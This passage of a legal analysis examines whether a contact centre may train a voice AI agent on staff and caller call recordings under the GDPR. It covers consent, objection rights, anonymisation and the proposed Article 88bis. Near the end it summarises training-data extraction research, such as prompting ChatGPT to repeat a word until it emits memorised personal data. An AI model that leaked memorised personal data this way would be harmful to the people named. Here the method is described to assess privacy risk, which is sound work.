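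The GDPR does not require a "particular situation" to be unique to one person. The centre might still argue that fear of redundancy does not qualify because all 300 call handlers share it, but a call handler near retirement, or one whose calls the engineers have chosen as examples to follow, could easily give individual reasons.

The centre would find it harder to show compelling grounds for keeping a call handler's calls after that person objects. If it has argued under the compatibility test that leaving out one handler would change nothing, it has no compelling reason to keep those calls. If it instead chose 40 excellent calls, it can argue that it needs them, but the handlers who took them then have a much stronger interest of their own.

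Several hundred objections might delay the project, because the engineers would be left with only former employees' calls and material from manuals. The GDPR gives each individual the right to object and has no procedure for a joint objection, but colleagues can send the same letter on the same day. They would need to do so before training starts.

### Impact assessments and callers' health details

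Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The Working Party's 2017 guidance on these assessments lists warning signs that include large-scale processing, new technology and data about vulnerable people, and it counts employees as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them. An assessment is usually required when two signs are present, and the centre's plan has all three of these.

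The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. The controller must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", and the centre would struggle to explain why a plan affecting 300 jobs was not an appropriate case. If a high risk remains after these measures, Article 36 requires the centre to consult the regulator before it begins processing. The GDPR does not require an employer to publish the assessment, so call handlers may never see the document that best explains the centre's plans.

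Legitimate interests alone cannot justify the use of special categories of data, including callers' medical details. Article 9 prohibits their use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. In the 2023 Meta judgment, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

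If one caller in a hundred mentions an illness, 20,000 of the centre's transcripts contain health data. Software can filter out many of these, but it would miss some, and the filtering also processes the sensitive details. If there were only a few hundred transcripts, an employee could read them all and discard the doubtful ones. The EDPB warns that using financial data may also have a serious impact on people, although debts are not a special category of data.

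### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Under the proposed Article 88c, a company developing or operating AI could have relied on legitimate interests, but would still have needed to show necessity and pass a balancing test. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards as data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

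In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said the GDPR did not need the article because companies could already rely on legitimate interests in some cases, as Opinion 28/2024 had explained. In the EDPB's press release, *Digital Omnibus*, the two regulators were more favourable to a proposed exception for sensitive data left in training sets by accident, but wanted safeguards throughout a system's life.

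Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also unconvinced. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected in March that Article 88c departed from the GDPR's technological neutrality. The Council's second compromise draft, dated 15 April, removed the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the removal as final.

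It was not final, and the removal was only partial. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, explains that the draft of 21 May kept much of the article's substance in a non-binding recital. The Commission had written that AI processing "may be pursued for" legitimate interests; in the recital, such processing "may be regarded as" serving one. The draft also dropped the unconditional right to object.

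Ireland took over the Council presidency from Cyprus on 1 July. By September, a leaked Irish draft had restored the provision as Article 88bis. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that EU ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed on a revised text on 21 October.

The agreed text covers the use of personal data "in the context of AI", as quoted in *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the article as allowing companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) when they develop or operate an AI system or model. The Council describes its changes more modestly, as "clarifications on the lawful ground for processing personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states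 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. According to noyb, the text passed "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Neither cites an official tally, but Rudl's account is more likely to be right because it names all three opponents and gives some of Germany's reasons. Germany's reported complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of a prior study of the effects, so it may have opposed the package as a whole without objecting to the AI clause.

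The Council's position is not law, so a contact centre that trains an AI agent this winter must follow the existing rules. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo reports that members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the political groups were still far apart on 6 October.

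### The dispute over Article 88bis

noyb calls the article "digital expropriation". It argues that companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, even data that people entered decades ago and even if they were never the company's customers. The Council did add references to the right to object and to the controller's general duties, but noyb points out that these apply anyway.

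The claim that the companies' interest would automatically prevail seems too strong. Cornelißen explains that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), to which the new article refers. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is more convincing, because repeating Article 21 gives people no new rights when processing is based on legitimate interests.

In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the teachers' union federation ETUCE made a more measured version of the objection before the vote. It warned that the article could create a presumption that AI development is valuable to society, which would tilt the balance against students and staff. It also feared weaker protection for data about employees' work and communications. At the contact centre, an employer could cite the article as proof that lawmakers approve of training AI on personal data, and a cautious regulator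 might hesitate to find that the call handlers' interests prevailed.

Supporters mainly want certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that writing legitimate interests into the law would remove doubts that have held back European AI, although other parts of the package could create new ones. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, blames the uncertainty on differing interpretations among national regulators. The UK, under broadly the same law, quickly decided that Meta could train a model on its users' public data, while the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that national authorities then had to interpret. Employers also criticised the spring drafts. Svenskt Näringsliv, which represents Swedish businesses, called the Council's retreat from simplification a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling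 av GDPR-regler*.

The argument for legal certainty is reasonable for developers who train large models on data from the web and do not know whether any legal basis will be accepted. It is weaker for the contact centre, which can already claim legitimate interests. The centre's main uncertainty is whether the call handlers' loss of work outweighs those interests, and the Council's text leaves that to the same balancing test as before.

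The unconditional right to object was the one clear advantage that the Commission's version offered call handlers over the present law and the Council's text. Each of the 300 could have removed their calls from the training data without giving a reason, and the centre could not have overridden their objection. Barczentewicz, who supported the Commission's article, described this right as half of a bargain in which developers got a clearer legal basis. The May draft dropped both, and in October the Council restored only the legal basis.

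The Council's exception for sensitive data could matter more in practice. It would cover health details that ended up in training data without the company setting out to collect them. Cornelißen writes that a company that found such details would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. An online shop whose callers sometimes mention a hospital stay could probably use this exception, but a health insurer could not plausibly claim that it collects details of its callers' illnesses incidentally.

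### Whether a settled legal basis would settle compatibility

Even if Article 88bis became law unchanged, it would probably not permit the centre to reuse its old transcripts. Article 5(1)(b) requires a new use to be compatible with the original purpose, and this requirement is separate from the need for a legal basis. When lawmakers have wanted to exempt a use from the compatibility test, they have declared it compatible, as they did for research. In Cornelißen's summary, Article 88bis refers only to the legal basis.

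An employer could try three ways around this. The first is to rely on the Belgian chamber's reasoning that a separate legal basis makes even an incompatible use lawful. If other regulators accepted that, the new article would let employers reuse almost any archive that passed the balancing test, and noyb's warning about old data would be largely justified. But the reasoning is weak, and a clause confirming a legal basis does not strengthen it.

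The employer could also argue that Article 88bis is one of the public-interest laws that exempt a use from the compatibility test, since ministers promote the package as good for competitiveness. This would be a very broad reading of the exemption, because a general permission for companies to pursue their own interests does not identify a public objective that a particular contact centre's AI agent would protect.

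Third, the employer could argue that the article would change people's expectations, because once it was in force everyone would know that companies may train AI on the data they hold. That might help with later recordings, but it would not change what a call handler could have expected in 2016.

The reform would therefore help the centre mostly with calls it has not yet recorded, provided its notices named the AI agent from the start. Parliament could still change this by declaring AI training a compatible purpose or by restoring the unconditional right to object.

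## Consent from employees and callers

Consent would solve two problems for the contact centre. It is a legal basis, so the centre would not have to show that its interests outweigh those of its call handlers and callers. It also permits a use that is incompatible with the original purpose, so the centre could train the voice AI agent on the two million old transcripts without passing the compatibility test. But the GDPR sets strict conditions for consent, and employers can rarely meet them when they ask their own staff.

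### What valid consent requires

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain how these requirements apply in practice.

People consent freely if they have a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Consent is specific if it relates to a stated purpose, and people must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another. A call handler who agrees to the assistance tool (use B) has not agreed to the voice AI agent (use C). For consent to be informed, people need to know at least who the controller is, what data it will use and why, and that they can withdraw consent. If the software vendor (use D) wants to rely on the same consent, the request has to name the vendor.

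Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a deliberate act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the controller must be able to prove that it met all these conditions.

An organisation that obtains consent must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The EDPB points out that consent cannot justify collecting data that the purpose does not require. Even if every call handler and caller agreed, the centre would still have to explain why it needed two million transcripts when a few thousand might be enough.

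### Why regulators doubt employees' consent

In its 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on their employer. It concluded that consent should not be the legal basis for most uses of data about employees, including freelancers.

The EDPB took the same view in 2020 but allowed exceptions. An employer can rely on consent if there will be "no adverse consequences at all whether or not they give consent". Its example is a film crew working in part of an office, where employees who don't want to appear in the background get an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. Little is at stake, and the employer has no reason to care who refuses.

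In 2019 the Greek regulator fined a PwC company €150,000 after a complaint that it required employees to consent to the use of their data, according to the EDPB's *Company fined 150,000 euros for infringements of the GDPR* (2019). According to the regulator's own summary (Hellenic DPA, 2019), the company gave staff the false impression that it was relying on consent when it was using another legal basis.

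Call handlers have particular reasons to worry about refusing consent. Pannini and Benassi found that workers saw their AI-generated scores drop without explanation and could not see the criteria. A call handler whose score fell a month after refusing could not tell whether the two were connected.

Two American disputes would not reassure employees who fear retaliation for refusing consent. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) union alleges that the outsourcing company Concentrix fired two call-centre workers for speaking out about their working conditions and the effects of AI (CWA's *The Price Workers Pay for Speaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*). In New Jersey, a remote employee of Sutherland Healthcare Solutions claims that the company dismissed her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day, according to Tech Times UK's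 *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). Both accounts are allegations, and neither dispute involved a refusal to have recordings used for training.

### Agreeing to help build one's replacement

Suppose the centre asks its call handlers whether it may train the AI agent on their calls, and admits that it will need far fewer people afterwards. Some handlers might still be able to consent freely. A handler could not save their own job by refusing, because the centre could build the AI agent from other people's calls. Agreeing would not protect the job either, so the handler seems to give up no protection by refusing. People also make such bargains knowingly. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, and it would be a little patronising to say that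 a call handler cannot make the same choice.

If the centre plans to cut 200 of its 300 jobs, it has to decide whom to dismiss. Every call handler will suspect that refusing consent counts against them, and the centre would find it almost impossible to prove that nobody felt this pressure. Carolan has similar doubts about Meta's employees, who were facing layoffs when the company introduced its tracking programme. The EDPB also requires that consenting, as well as refusing, should have no adverse consequences, but a call handler who helps to build the AI agent may lose their job to it.

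A binding guarantee against redundancy would make free consent much more plausible. Former employees can also refuse more easily, provided the centre does not make severance pay depend on their consent.

If the presumption against employee consent prevents an employer from relying on it, the employer will probably turn to legitimate interests, which do not require anyone's agreement. Call handlers then have no veto, only a right to object, which the employer can sometimes override. The call centre could still ask each call handler for permission and respect every refusal, as a safeguard under legitimate interests. It would have to tell them clearly that its legal basis was legitimate interests, not consent, or it would repeat PwC's mistake.

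### The recordings xAI wanted from its staff

In April 2025 a lawyer for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a group of employees that it needed their biometric data to train chatbot avatars to look and act like people in conversation. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* draws this account from the Wall Street Journal. The company instructed the employees, who worked as "AI tutors", to sign a release form. The form gave xAI a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, copy and share their faces and voices and to pass those rights on to others, according to *xAI used employee biometric data to train Elon Musk’s AI girlfriend*.

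Dozens of xAI employees raised concerns about a request to provide recordings for AI training. *xAI workers balked over training request to help “give Grok a face”* reports that the project was supposed to help Grok, the company's chatbot, learn what a face is and interpret emotions. But a lead engineer also told staff that xAI "might eventually use" the data to build "avatars of people". A later notice described providing recordings as a "job requirement", LatestLY (2025) reports. The company denies forcing anyone, according to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*.

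If the GDPR had applied, the release form would have failed as consent. Employees cannot freely refuse a job requirement, a use that "might eventually" happen is not a specific purpose, and a perpetual licence is hard to reconcile with a right to withdraw at any time. Meta at first refused its US staff any opt-out and did not ask for a signature.

### Four ways to ask the call handlers

A clause in the employment contract is the weakest way to obtain consent, though it would be the easiest for the centre. Article 7(4) targets contracts that depend on consent to unnecessary uses of data, and the centre can employ people to answer calls without using those calls to train software. A single signature would also accept both the job and the data use, whereas consent needs a separate act. According to International Business Times, the outsourcing company Teleperformance was pressing call-centre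 workers in Colombia in 2021 to sign a contract that allowed AI cameras in their homes. If half of the 300 call handlers refused to sign such a clause, the centre still could not use the other half's calls, because those handlers would have signed under the same pressure.

A separate form with an unticked box for each use is better. If the form explains each use clearly, consent can be specific, informed and unambiguous. Whether consent is free depends on what happens to employees who leave a box blank, and it would help if managers never saw the answers. If half the staff refused, the centre would have to remove their calls, including their part of any call they transferred to a colleague. At the present rate, it would still record about 500,000 calls a year from the other half. But it might lose the calls it most wanted, because the best call handlers may be the least willing to contribute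 after the Alibaba experiment, in which an assistance tool lowered the top performers' customer ratings.

An opt-out is not consent, even if employees face no penalty for using it. The EDPB rules out opt-out boxes, and the Working Party had already said that employees do not consent by leaving default settings unchanged. The centre would need legitimate interests as its legal basis, with the opt-out as a safeguard. If half the staff opted out, the centre would have to exclude their calls, and it could use the rest only if it passed the balancing test. Far fewer than half would probably opt out, since people tend to leave defaults alone.

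The most promising design is for the centre to record the calls of a small group of paid volunteers specifically to train the AI agent. The purpose is clear from the start, so no compatibility test applies. Everyone else works as before, like the employees who moved to another desk during the filming.

Payment doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. The EDPB accepts some incentives, but the controller must prove that people still chose freely. In one of its examples, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts and goes back to general ones, which is not a penalty. By analogy, the centre could stop paying a volunteer who left the scheme, but it should not demand back what it had already paid, and it should keep the bonus modest. If it cut basic pay and restored the difference only for volunteers, it would be penalising employees who refused.

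With 30 volunteers taking 15 calls a day each, the centre would record more than 3,000 calls in seven working days, roughly what Echeverria and colleagues began with. If half the staff refused to take part, it would still have 150 people to fill 30 places. Those who refused would keep control of their recordings but could still lose their jobs to the AI agent, so each might reasonably conclude that it was better to take the money. This weakness is inherent in individual consent, and it is why some unions would rather negotiate a collective agreement.

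#### Paying outsiders instead

The paid schemes that made the news in 2026 mostly recruit people from outside the company, which avoids the problem of an employer's power over its own staff. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform where gig workers film tasks from their own point of view to train robots. The company says its customers include three leading AI labs. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app, better known for supplying line cooks, that pays people to wear a camera while they do chores. Mindrift's job listing *Record Videos at Home for AI* offers $70 for a set of short home videos and is open to people in 17 EU countries and the United States.

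The company Voices sells customer service recordings by professional voice talent, who read custom scripts so that AI platforms can clone their voices (Lagonsin (2026), in *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform*). These speakers agreed to supply their voices, but their recordings do not teach an AI agent how to calm a customer who has been charged twice. A call centre needs people who know the work to teach that, and its own call handlers are the obvious candidates.

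Freelancers can depend on a client too. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries about tracking and biometric checks on Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI systems for Scale AI. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator has decided the complaints yet. If the Working Party was right to include freelancers in its warning, their agreement may not be enough when their access to paid work depends on it.

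### Asking the callers

Callers can refuse more easily than employees because they do not work for the centre, but they still need a way to do so. A caller who hears a recorded announcement and says nothing has not consented, since merely continuing to use a service does not count. The EDPB accepts a key press or a spoken confirmation on the telephone. The centre could therefore say, "Press 1 if we may use this call to build software that answers calls, or 2 if not." Callers who press 2 must get the same service. If refusing meant a longer wait, callers who pressed 1 would not have consented freely, and the centre could not defend itself by arguing that they were free to use a competitor.

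If the message mentions health details and asks for specific confirmation, pressing a key can amount to the explicit consent that Article 9 requires. That consent would cover only the caller's own health details, so someone who calls about a mother with dementia cannot consent for her just by pressing a key.

Even if only one caller in five agreed, the 30 volunteers would record about 90 usable calls a day and reach 3,000 in roughly seven weeks. The recordings might be unrepresentative, because people who are angry, bereaved or in debt are probably less likely to press 1. Their calls are also the hardest for an AI agent to handle. Asking the million or so callers in the old archive would be far less practical, and the centre could not treat unanswered letters as agreement.

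### When only one speaker agrees

Consent covers only data about the person who gives it, but the same words can be about two people. In a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. Similarly, a call handler who says, "I'm sorry about your husband, I'll freeze the account today", reveals the caller's bereavement and how the handler responds to it. The call centre needs a legal basis for using each person's data, though no regulator appears to have ruled on a call where only one speaker consents.

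If the caller agrees but the call handler does not, the centre could keep the caller's side after removing the handler's name and any remarks about the handler. Separating the two sides is fairly easy when each has its own audio channel, as in the recordings that Echeverria and colleagues used. The caller's words could help the AI agent recognise what people want, or supply realistic questions for testing it, but they would not teach it how to answer.

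If the call handler agrees and the caller does not, the handler's side of the recording is available. It is the more valuable half, but it is harder to separate from the caller's information because handlers read back addresses, repeat account numbers and refer to what the caller has said. Masking would remove some of this, but an answer such as "then you won't need to pay while you're in hospital" would still reveal something about the caller to anyone who can trace the call. It would be safer to ask the handler to write down afterwards how to solve that kind of problem, without mentioning the caller. The centre could also have two volunteers act out the call, so that both speakers have agreed.

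The centre might prefer to rely on consent for callers and legitimate interests for call handlers. The GDPR allows different legal bases for different people, if the centre chooses them in advance and tells everyone. This would be odd, because callers could refuse, while call handlers, whose jobs are at stake, would have only the right to object. The centre cannot ask for consent and then switch to legitimate interests when someone refuses. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to tell people that the use of their data depends on consent while relying on another legal basis.

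### Withdrawing consent

A caller who consented by pressing one key should not have to wait in a queue for twenty minutes to withdraw. The EDPB criticises a music festival that collected consent with a click but required a telephone call in office hours to withdraw it. The centre could offer an automated option on the same number, and volunteers could use the same online form on which they joined. To find a person's calls after they withdraw, the centre would also need to keep a record linking each person to their calls, which limits how thoroughly it can strip identifiers from the training set.

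If someone withdraws consent before training starts, the centre must remove their calls from the training set and delete that copy. It may keep the original recordings for coaching if that is a separate purpose with its own legal basis. It may not use the calls for training under another legal basis, a point also stressed in a JD Supra summary of the Greek decision.

Withdrawing consent after training does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the centre must delete the training copy of the person's calls and leave them out of the next version. The same applies to personal data in material that engineers have extracted, such as a volunteer's distinctive phrases in a playbook or a caller's details in a searchable store of answers. Deleting an entry from such a store is simple, but removing its influence from a model's weights is much harder. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation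 in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) found no practical way to do so without considerable cost.

The consequences are worse for the centre if the consent was never valid. In another of the EDPB's examples, an app stops working properly when a user withdraws consent to an unnecessary use of her phone's motion sensor. The EDPB concludes that she never validly consented and that the company must delete all the movement data it collected that way. If the centre gave worse shifts to volunteers who left the scheme, it could lose the right to use everything it had recorded from them. The remaining volunteers could also argue that their consent was never free.

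## Anonymised records and models that have already been trained

A contact centre that cannot get valid consent might anonymise its transcripts instead. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so purpose limitation would no longer restrict how the centre used them. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, confirm this. But anonymisation helps only if the centre is allowed to process the transcripts in order to anonymise them, and if nobody can identify the speakers afterwards.

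### Anonymising as a new use of the data

As long as anyone in a transcript is identifiable, anything the centre does to it, including masking and rewriting, is processing of personal data. In a 2014 opinion, which the EDPB's draft would update, the Article 29 Working Party treated anonymising as further processing that must be compatible with the original purpose. It was willing to accept that anonymising is compatible if the method reliably produces anonymous data.

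Call handlers could object that anonymisation is the wrong purpose to assess. The centre would be anonymising their calls to train the voice AI agent (use C), so the possible consequences include losing their jobs, just as if the engineers had used the raw transcripts. The employer would answer that data protection law no longer applies to a text once nobody in it is identifiable.

The call handlers' reading fits Article 6(4) better, because the Article refers to the purpose of the further processing, which here is to build the AI agent. But regulators generally encourage anonymisation and would probably hesitate to treat it as the harmful step. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB recommends anonymising or pseudonymising real data, or replacing it with synthetic data, to reduce the personal data in a training set. It still expects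 the developer to comply with purpose limitation.

Whichever reading prevails, the centre still needs a legal basis for the anonymising and must announce it beforehand.

### One call, anonymised in stages

Suppose a caller named Marta Kovacs rings at 2.14 on a Sunday morning. She gives her account number and says the fridge she bought on Friday has stopped working, with her son's insulin inside. The call handler, Niamh, replies, "Right so, insulin first, fridge second. I nursed for eleven years, and it'll be grand in a cool bag till morning. I'll put you on the first van."

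A call handler might mention during a night shift call that they used to be a nurse. Masking software replaces the caller's and handler's names and the account number, but the transcript still has a date and time, and the rota shows who was on duty. If four handlers worked that night, it is easy to work out which of them took the call.

The engineers then delete the date, the time and the file number, and leave out the audio, because anyone who knows Niamh would recognise her voice. The rota can no longer be used to identify her, but her colleagues would still recognise a former nurse who says "right so". The EDPB lists colleagues and rogue employees among the people whose knowledge may matter when assessing whether someone is identifiable. In its view, a person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a given context, for example as "the one with the northern accent",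 and so treat them differently, even without knowing their name.

Marta's sister might also recognise the call from the fridge and the insulin. Hiding one person in a conversation does not hide the others. The EDPB made this point in May about a plan to have Google share search data with rival search engines. The board's chair, Talus (2026), wrote to the European Commission that the planned anonymisation covered only the user who typed a query. The GDPR would still apply in full to data about anyone else in the query. Marta's son, who never spoke to the centre, is in the same position as the people named in those queries.

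In a third round, the engineers delete the nursing career, change "insulin" to "medicine" and turn the fridge into "a new appliance", but the cool bag still hints at what the medicine was. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of problem in tables of data, including records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The researchers could discard more than four-fifths of the bank data and lose only 2% of a model's accuracy. But the deletions did not reliably stop an attacker from reconstructing the missing values or matching records to people, because the remaining values were related to the missing ones. Conversations probably contain at least as many details that could reveal what was deleted.

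Niamh's phrasing is harder to deal with. Plenty of people in an Irish call centre say "right so", but about 6,700 of the transcripts are hers, and software that compares writing styles might group many of them together. If the filter missed a mention of her nursing career in just one, that call could identify her in the rest. The EDPB's draft sets three tests, which are whether someone can link records in this way, isolate one person's record, or infer facts about them. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to analyse it further.

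The centre could also identify Niamh much more simply. If it keeps its original archive for coaching, an employee can paste a sentence from the cleaned transcript into a search box and find the call it came from. The transcript would therefore remain personal data for the centre, even if a stranger could not identify her from it.

Finally, the engineers could discard the dialogue and keep only an instruction: if a faulty appliance puts medicine at risk, explain how to keep the medicine cool, then book the earliest delivery. An instruction that draws on several people's calls is very probably anonymous, even for the centre.

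The AI agent needs that same instruction to take the next call in Niamh's place. Full anonymisation would therefore protect her privacy without reducing the threat to her job. It may even weaken her position, because once the data is outside the GDPR, she can no longer object to its use or rely on a balancing test in which her job might have counted. Whether the centre owes her anything for the know-how is a separate question.

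Anonymising a whole archive is difficult. The EDPB requires the risk of identification to be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for everyone in the data set. An organisation that does not handle anonymous and personal records separately must treat the whole set as personal data. If the cleaning failed in one transcript out of 10,000, the centre's two million transcripts would include 200 failures. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify the speakers, and recommends checking the risk again as techniques improve.

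### Pseudonymised transcripts in the vendor's hands

A software vendor that receives the transcripts (use D) has no archive to search, so the same text can be personal data for the centre and anonymous for the vendor, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several of those affected complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the EU, press release, *Judgment of the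 Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The case fell under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. The Court held that someone's opinion necessarily relates to that person, so a regulator need not examine its content, purpose and effect to establish the connection. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it.

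But in deciding whether the SRB had a duty to inform people, the Court looked at the SRB's position when it collected their comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

The contact centre is in the SRB's position because it knows who the speakers are. It should therefore have named the vendor, or at least the type of recipient, when it recorded the calls. It must also keep treating the transcripts as personal data, so giving them to the vendor must still pass the compatibility test. Removing names first would improve its safeguards but would not exempt it from the test.

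The GDPR might not apply to the vendor if the vendor decides for itself what to do with the transcripts. In an example from the EDPB, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, and whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute itself can find out. If the vendor only builds a system on the centre's instructions, it is a processor, and the transcripts are personal data for both companies.

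The data is anonymous for an independent vendor only if the vendor cannot identify the speakers. A vendor that also runs the centre's telephone system may hold the recordings and staff numbers. One that lacks the skill to re-identify people could hire a specialist, and the EDPB counts that as a means the vendor might use. If the vendor is reasonably likely to pass transcripts to another contact centre, and some of Niamh's former colleagues there could recognise her, the data is personal for the vendor too.

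A contract that forbids re-identification helps only a little. The EDPB does not treat it as equal to a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it, and wants contracts only to reinforce technical measures. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports criticism that the board was more generous about Google. In its letter, the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, although it considered the click data highly unique. But it also called its comments "highly contextual" and warned that the measures might not be enough elsewhere, so a vendor that bought call transcripts could not safely rely on the same measures.

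If the GDPR does not apply to the vendor, call handlers lose their GDPR rights against it. They would have to raise any objection with the call centre before it sent the files.

#### The proposed Article 25a

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed a narrower definition of personal data and a new Article 41a on pseudonymisation. The Council deleted both in its first compromise, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because that would affect the scope of data protection law (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*).

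Part of the idea survived in Article 25a, which the governments agreed on in October. In a paper on what seems to be an earlier version, then numbered Article 29a, the Council of the EU had proposed moving some of the GDPR's explanatory text on identification into a binding article and asking the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation. As Cornelißen summarises Article 25a, pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. If that third party passes the data to someone who can, this again counts as processing personal data. Processors are always subject to the GDPR.

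This largely restates the Court's ruling and the EDPB's reading of it, so it would change little for use D. It could still make such sales more common, because a vendor's lawyers would rather cite an article than a judgment that depends on the facts. The centre would gain much less, because the recordings would still be personal data for the centre.

### What a model remembers

If the centre has already trained a model, the question is whether the model itself contains personal data. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it can also memorise passages and reproduce them exactly when given the right prompt. This happens more often with larger models and with text that appears many times in the training data.

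In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it memorised from its training data. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages word for word, some containing personal details.

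Fine-tuning is closer to what the centre would do. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on legal, medical and email text, then tried to extract names and other personal details. They also tested a form of differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single sentence has much influence on the model. This reduced the leakage, but they could still extract about 3% of the personal details. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, so the figure is a poor guide to how much they would leak, but it shows that a recognised safeguard can leave a measurable risk.

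A model trained on the contact centre's transcripts is most likely to memorise the scripted greeting, which is harmless. A more serious risk is that it memorises the words of a caller who rings every week about the same debt, or the favourite expressions a call handler repeats across thousands of transcripts.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 sets the test for calling a model anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract training data about people directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, intentionally or by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide case by case, using the developer's documentation, which can cover how the developer limited the personal data in the training set, made people harder to identify and tested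 the model against attacks.

This is more demanding than the Belgian chamber's approach nine months earlier, when it accepted the bank's word on this point. The contact centre would need to attack its own model, for instance by giving it the first half of real calls and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Account numbers are easy to find in the model's answers, but it takes someone who knows Niamh to decide whether a turn of phrase is hers.

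This test does not cover the rest of the system. The centre has to check any playbook or searchable store of answers separately, because these keep their text in readable form and anyone with access can read any personal data in them.

### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB considers three situations in which a company trained a model unlawfully.

In the first case, the model contains personal data and the company that trained it also puts it into service. Regulators should examine whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later use. The contact centre would struggle to show that the purposes are separate, because it trained the model to answer its own calls.

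In the second, a different company uses the model. That company should have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should include where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach, and it should be more thorough for riskier uses. Under use D, the vendor's customers would therefore have to ask whose calls went into the product. An employer that buys a ready-made AI agent to avoid using its own archive has the same duty if the model contains personal data.

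In the third case, the company makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If using the model then involves no personal data from training, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR would still apply to new callers' data, but the centre could process that data lawfully.

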